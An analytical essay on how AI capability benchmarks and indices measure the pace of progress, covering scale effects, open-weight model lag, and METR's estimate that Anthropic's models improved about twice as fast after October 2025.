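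| One fixed test on which reasoning training helps little | Little or no bend | No bend |

If Epoch is right about why progress on WeirdML didn't speed up, WeirdML belongs in the last row, and we can't use its straight trend to tell whether AI progress sped up. The first kind of evidence would be the most useful, but it is hard to get because most questions that a 2022 model could sometimes answer are too easy for a 2026 model.

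Looking at companies separately, nostalgebraist finds that the 2024 speed-up in ECI came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no change of pace that year, but their ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in late 2025.

If the ECI scale were stretched above a certain score, every company's trend should steepen when its models pass that score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an ECI of 130, was among the best models in mid-2024, so Anthropic reached the relevant range at about the same time as OpenAI. Anthropic's trend did not steepen, which is good evidence against a simple stretch. It is weaker evidence against a tilt towards reasoning, because OpenAI released reasoning models first and would have benefited first.

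Both accounts could be partly right. Reasoning training clearly raised scores on maths and programming, and newer benchmarks probably gave those subjects more weight. In that case, progress did speed up in 2024, but we can't say that general ability began to improve exactly twice as fast.

### Did hard tasks gain more than easy ones?

An index could rise because models get better at everything or because they make special progress on hard tasks. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CurveShift*, tried to tell these apart. They began with METR's tasks and calculated how many percentage points a year models' success rates gained before and after September 2024:

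| Human time | Before | After | After, as predicted from one rising ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 29 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 39 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 26 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 13 |

The fastest gains moved from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of 15 minutes or more. A Rasch model that gives each AI model only one ability shows much the same shift (last column), so a new ability specific to hard tasks isn't needed to explain it. Success rates rise fastest in the middle of the logistic curve, and as AI models improve, the tasks there are increasingly the long ones.

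The prediction is too high for tasks of 1 to 4 minutes and too low for tasks over 4 hours. The extra progress on the longest tasks might come from better models or from better scaffolds, the software that runs the models. The two are hard to separate because evaluators almost always run newer models with newer scaffolds. Only one scaffold has results from both periods on the longest tasks, and only one of those results is from a model released after September 2024.

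Meng and colleagues therefore turned to LiveCodeBench, which has 1,055 problems from programming contests. Models write their answers without a scaffold, and people had labelled the problems easy, medium or hard before any model attempted them. The researchers estimated the ability of 66 models from the easy and medium problems alone, then checked whether the newer models did better on the hard problems than those estimates predicted.

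The newer models did better by about 0.40 in log-odds, enough to raise a success rate from 18% to 25%. The 95% interval, allowing for chance in the choice of problems, is 0.16 to 0.67.

The size of this extra gain depends on how sharply hard problems separate strong models from weak ones, which is also an issue in the dispute over ECI. The figure of 0.40 assumes that hard problems separate models as sharply as the others do. In the data, they appear to be only 0.83 times as sharp, which would raise the extra gain to 0.74. If they were about 1.22 times as sharp, the extra gain would disappear. Sharper separation on hard problems can therefore look like an extra gain, but it doesn't seem to explain the one here.

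Much of the effect comes from OpenAI's models. Without them, the estimate before a small correction for bias falls from 0.45 to 0.15. When Meng and colleagues allow for chance in the choice of companies, the interval includes zero. The estimate also grows as they move the start of the new period later, from 0.20 for spring 2024 to 0.67 for the start of 2025. This looks more like a gradual change than a sudden one in September 2024.

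These results support using a single number as a rough summary of progress in programming. They don't show whether that number began to rise faster in 2024, because a Rasch model can describe steady and accelerating gains in ability equally well.

### When an index keeps its name but changes its scale

Some apparent changes in the pace of progress come only from changes to the index used to measure it. Artificial Analysis, an organisation that tests most widely available models, publishes a score that combines several benchmarks. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* points out that the organisation rescales this score whenever it revises the benchmarks. Across these revisions, the median ratio of models' new scores to their old ones has ranged from 0.56 to 0.88.

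Suppose the best model scores 60 on the old version, and the ratio at the next revision is 0.56. Its score drops to about 34 on the new version. If a new model then scores 45 on the new version, someone who puts old and new scores in one series would see a fall from 60 to 45, although the new model is better.

The usual fix is to link the versions through models that have scores on both. Dividing the new model's 45 by 0.56 gives 80 on the old scale, so the best score appears to have risen by 20 points. But one ratio may not suit every model, because harder benchmarks usually reduce weak models' scores by a larger percentage than strong models' scores. If strong models typically kept 70% of their old scores, the new model's 45 would equal only 64 on the old scale, a gain of 4 points.

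*Economic Depreciation* sometimes uses a linked version of this index, but for most of its analysis it fits its own scale to the individual benchmark scores. This avoids relying on a single ratio but still requires assuming a curve that relates ability to scores. A simpler precaution is to take every score on a chart from the same version of the index, which requires retesting old models.

### Measuring a lead in months

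A comparison in months avoids some of these problems. To find how far a model lags behind the frontier, look up the date on which any model first reached its score, and count the months since then. Here is an invented example:

| Model | Date | Score | Log-odds | 2^(score/10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First closed model | 1 June | 60% | 0.41 | 64 |
| Second closed model | 1 September | 70% | 0.85 | 128 |
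| Third closed model | 1 November | 80% | 1.39 | 256 |
| Open-weight model | 1 December | 70% | 0.85 | 128 |

The open-weight model is behind the best closed model by 10 points, 0.54 or 128, depending on the axis. On all three axes, the frontier reached the open-weight model's level on 1 September, so the open-weight model is three months behind. Any other rescaling that keeps the order of the models would give the same lag.

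This is no longer exactly true if analysts draw a line between releases. If the open-weight model had scored 65%, a straight line through the raw scores would put the frontier at that level in mid-July, a lag of four and a half months. On the exponential axis, the lag would be nearly five months. The lag is three months on every axis if analysts instead use the release date of the first closed model to score at least 65%.

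In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka used Artificial Analysis scores to calculate that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, Epoch AI put the open-weight lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. We would therefore expect an open-weight model to match the level a closed model reaches in January by about April on general benchmarks, and by July or August in cybersecurity.

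The two figures don't necessarily mean that open-weight models are twice as far behind in cybersecurity. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public on 4 November, after Epoch's estimate. A lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so estimates from different months can differ even if the long-run gap is the same. Measuring the lag in months also doesn't correct for a poor choice of test. If open-weight developers train more heavily for general benchmarks, the three-month figure will be too low, as would a gap measured on any other scale.

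A shorter lag doesn't always mean a smaller gap in capability. A gap of 4 ECI points is a six-month lag when the frontier improves by 8 points a year, but a three-month lag when it improves by 16. If the frontier and the followers both double their pace, the lag halves even though the followers are no closer on the index.

For the same reason, a lag can show whether one company gained on another, but not whether the frontier sped up in 2024.

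### METR's estimate for Anthropic

In November 2026, METR used a version of ECI to estimate how much progress had sped up at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team had spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

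The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of ECI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

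The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because it applies to only one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier progress may look slower than it was, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Or its rivals' models may be more tuned to benchmarks, which would make their scores more misleading.

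The measured speed-up also depends on how the scale is spaced. If each point above a certain score represented only two-thirds as much capability as a point below it, a measured speed-up of 1.9 would really be 1.27. The interval doesn't account for this possibility. Other companies' results offer a partial check, since a stretch in the scale should affect every company that passes the same score. According to nostalgebraist, the frontier's slope stayed roughly constant for some time after OpenAI's break in 2024, which makes a large stretch less likely.

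The estimate also depends on where the break is placed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses Anthropic's earlier estimates, which ranged from a speed-up of 1.86 to 4.28 times. The highest puts the break at Claude Opus 4.6, with growth of 15.7 ECI points a year before it and 67.4 after. But Claude Mythos Preview came only two months after Opus 4.6 and scored about 8 points more. One jump that large in so short a time produces a very steep line, whether or not later models keep up that pace.

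Data from unreleased models help distinguish a one-time jump in capability from a lasting change in the rate of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the trend. Adding Anthropic's internal models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

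Progress may have both jumped and sped up. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. If the earlier slope was about 15 points a year, this implies about 25 points over the next year, compared with 29 on METR's trend. Two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones and may be different versions of them. If so, the chart contains less independent evidence than the number of data points suggests.

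METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though it lacks decisive evidence and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the amount. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic got the same boost from large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI had got a year earlier. Each company's rate of progress about doubled once, but whether the cause was the same can't be determined from the public trend lines.

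The exact ratio matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra believes Anthropic has already crossed it. Applying the threshold requires an interval scale, and METR's estimated range for the ratio, 1.5 to 2.8, includes values both below and above two.

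Small changes in the ratio also greatly change the implied speed-up of research. Suppose half of earlier progress came from more training compute and half from better methods, and compute keeps growing at its old rate. To double overall progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so Cotra's simple model squares this number, and AI would have to make research labour about nine times as productive. With METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers, methods would have to improve 1.8 times as fast, and labour would have to be only about three times as productive.

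News reports tended to omit the claim's limits. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) begins by stating that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the estimate applies to more complex work.

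Outsiders can't check most of the other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. According to Cotra, the redactions include METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the speed-up. METR was free to publish its main conclusions. It warned that much of the redacted evidence has more than one plausible interpretation. Readers therefore have to rely heavily on AECI, which METR found less informative than much of the redacted evidence.
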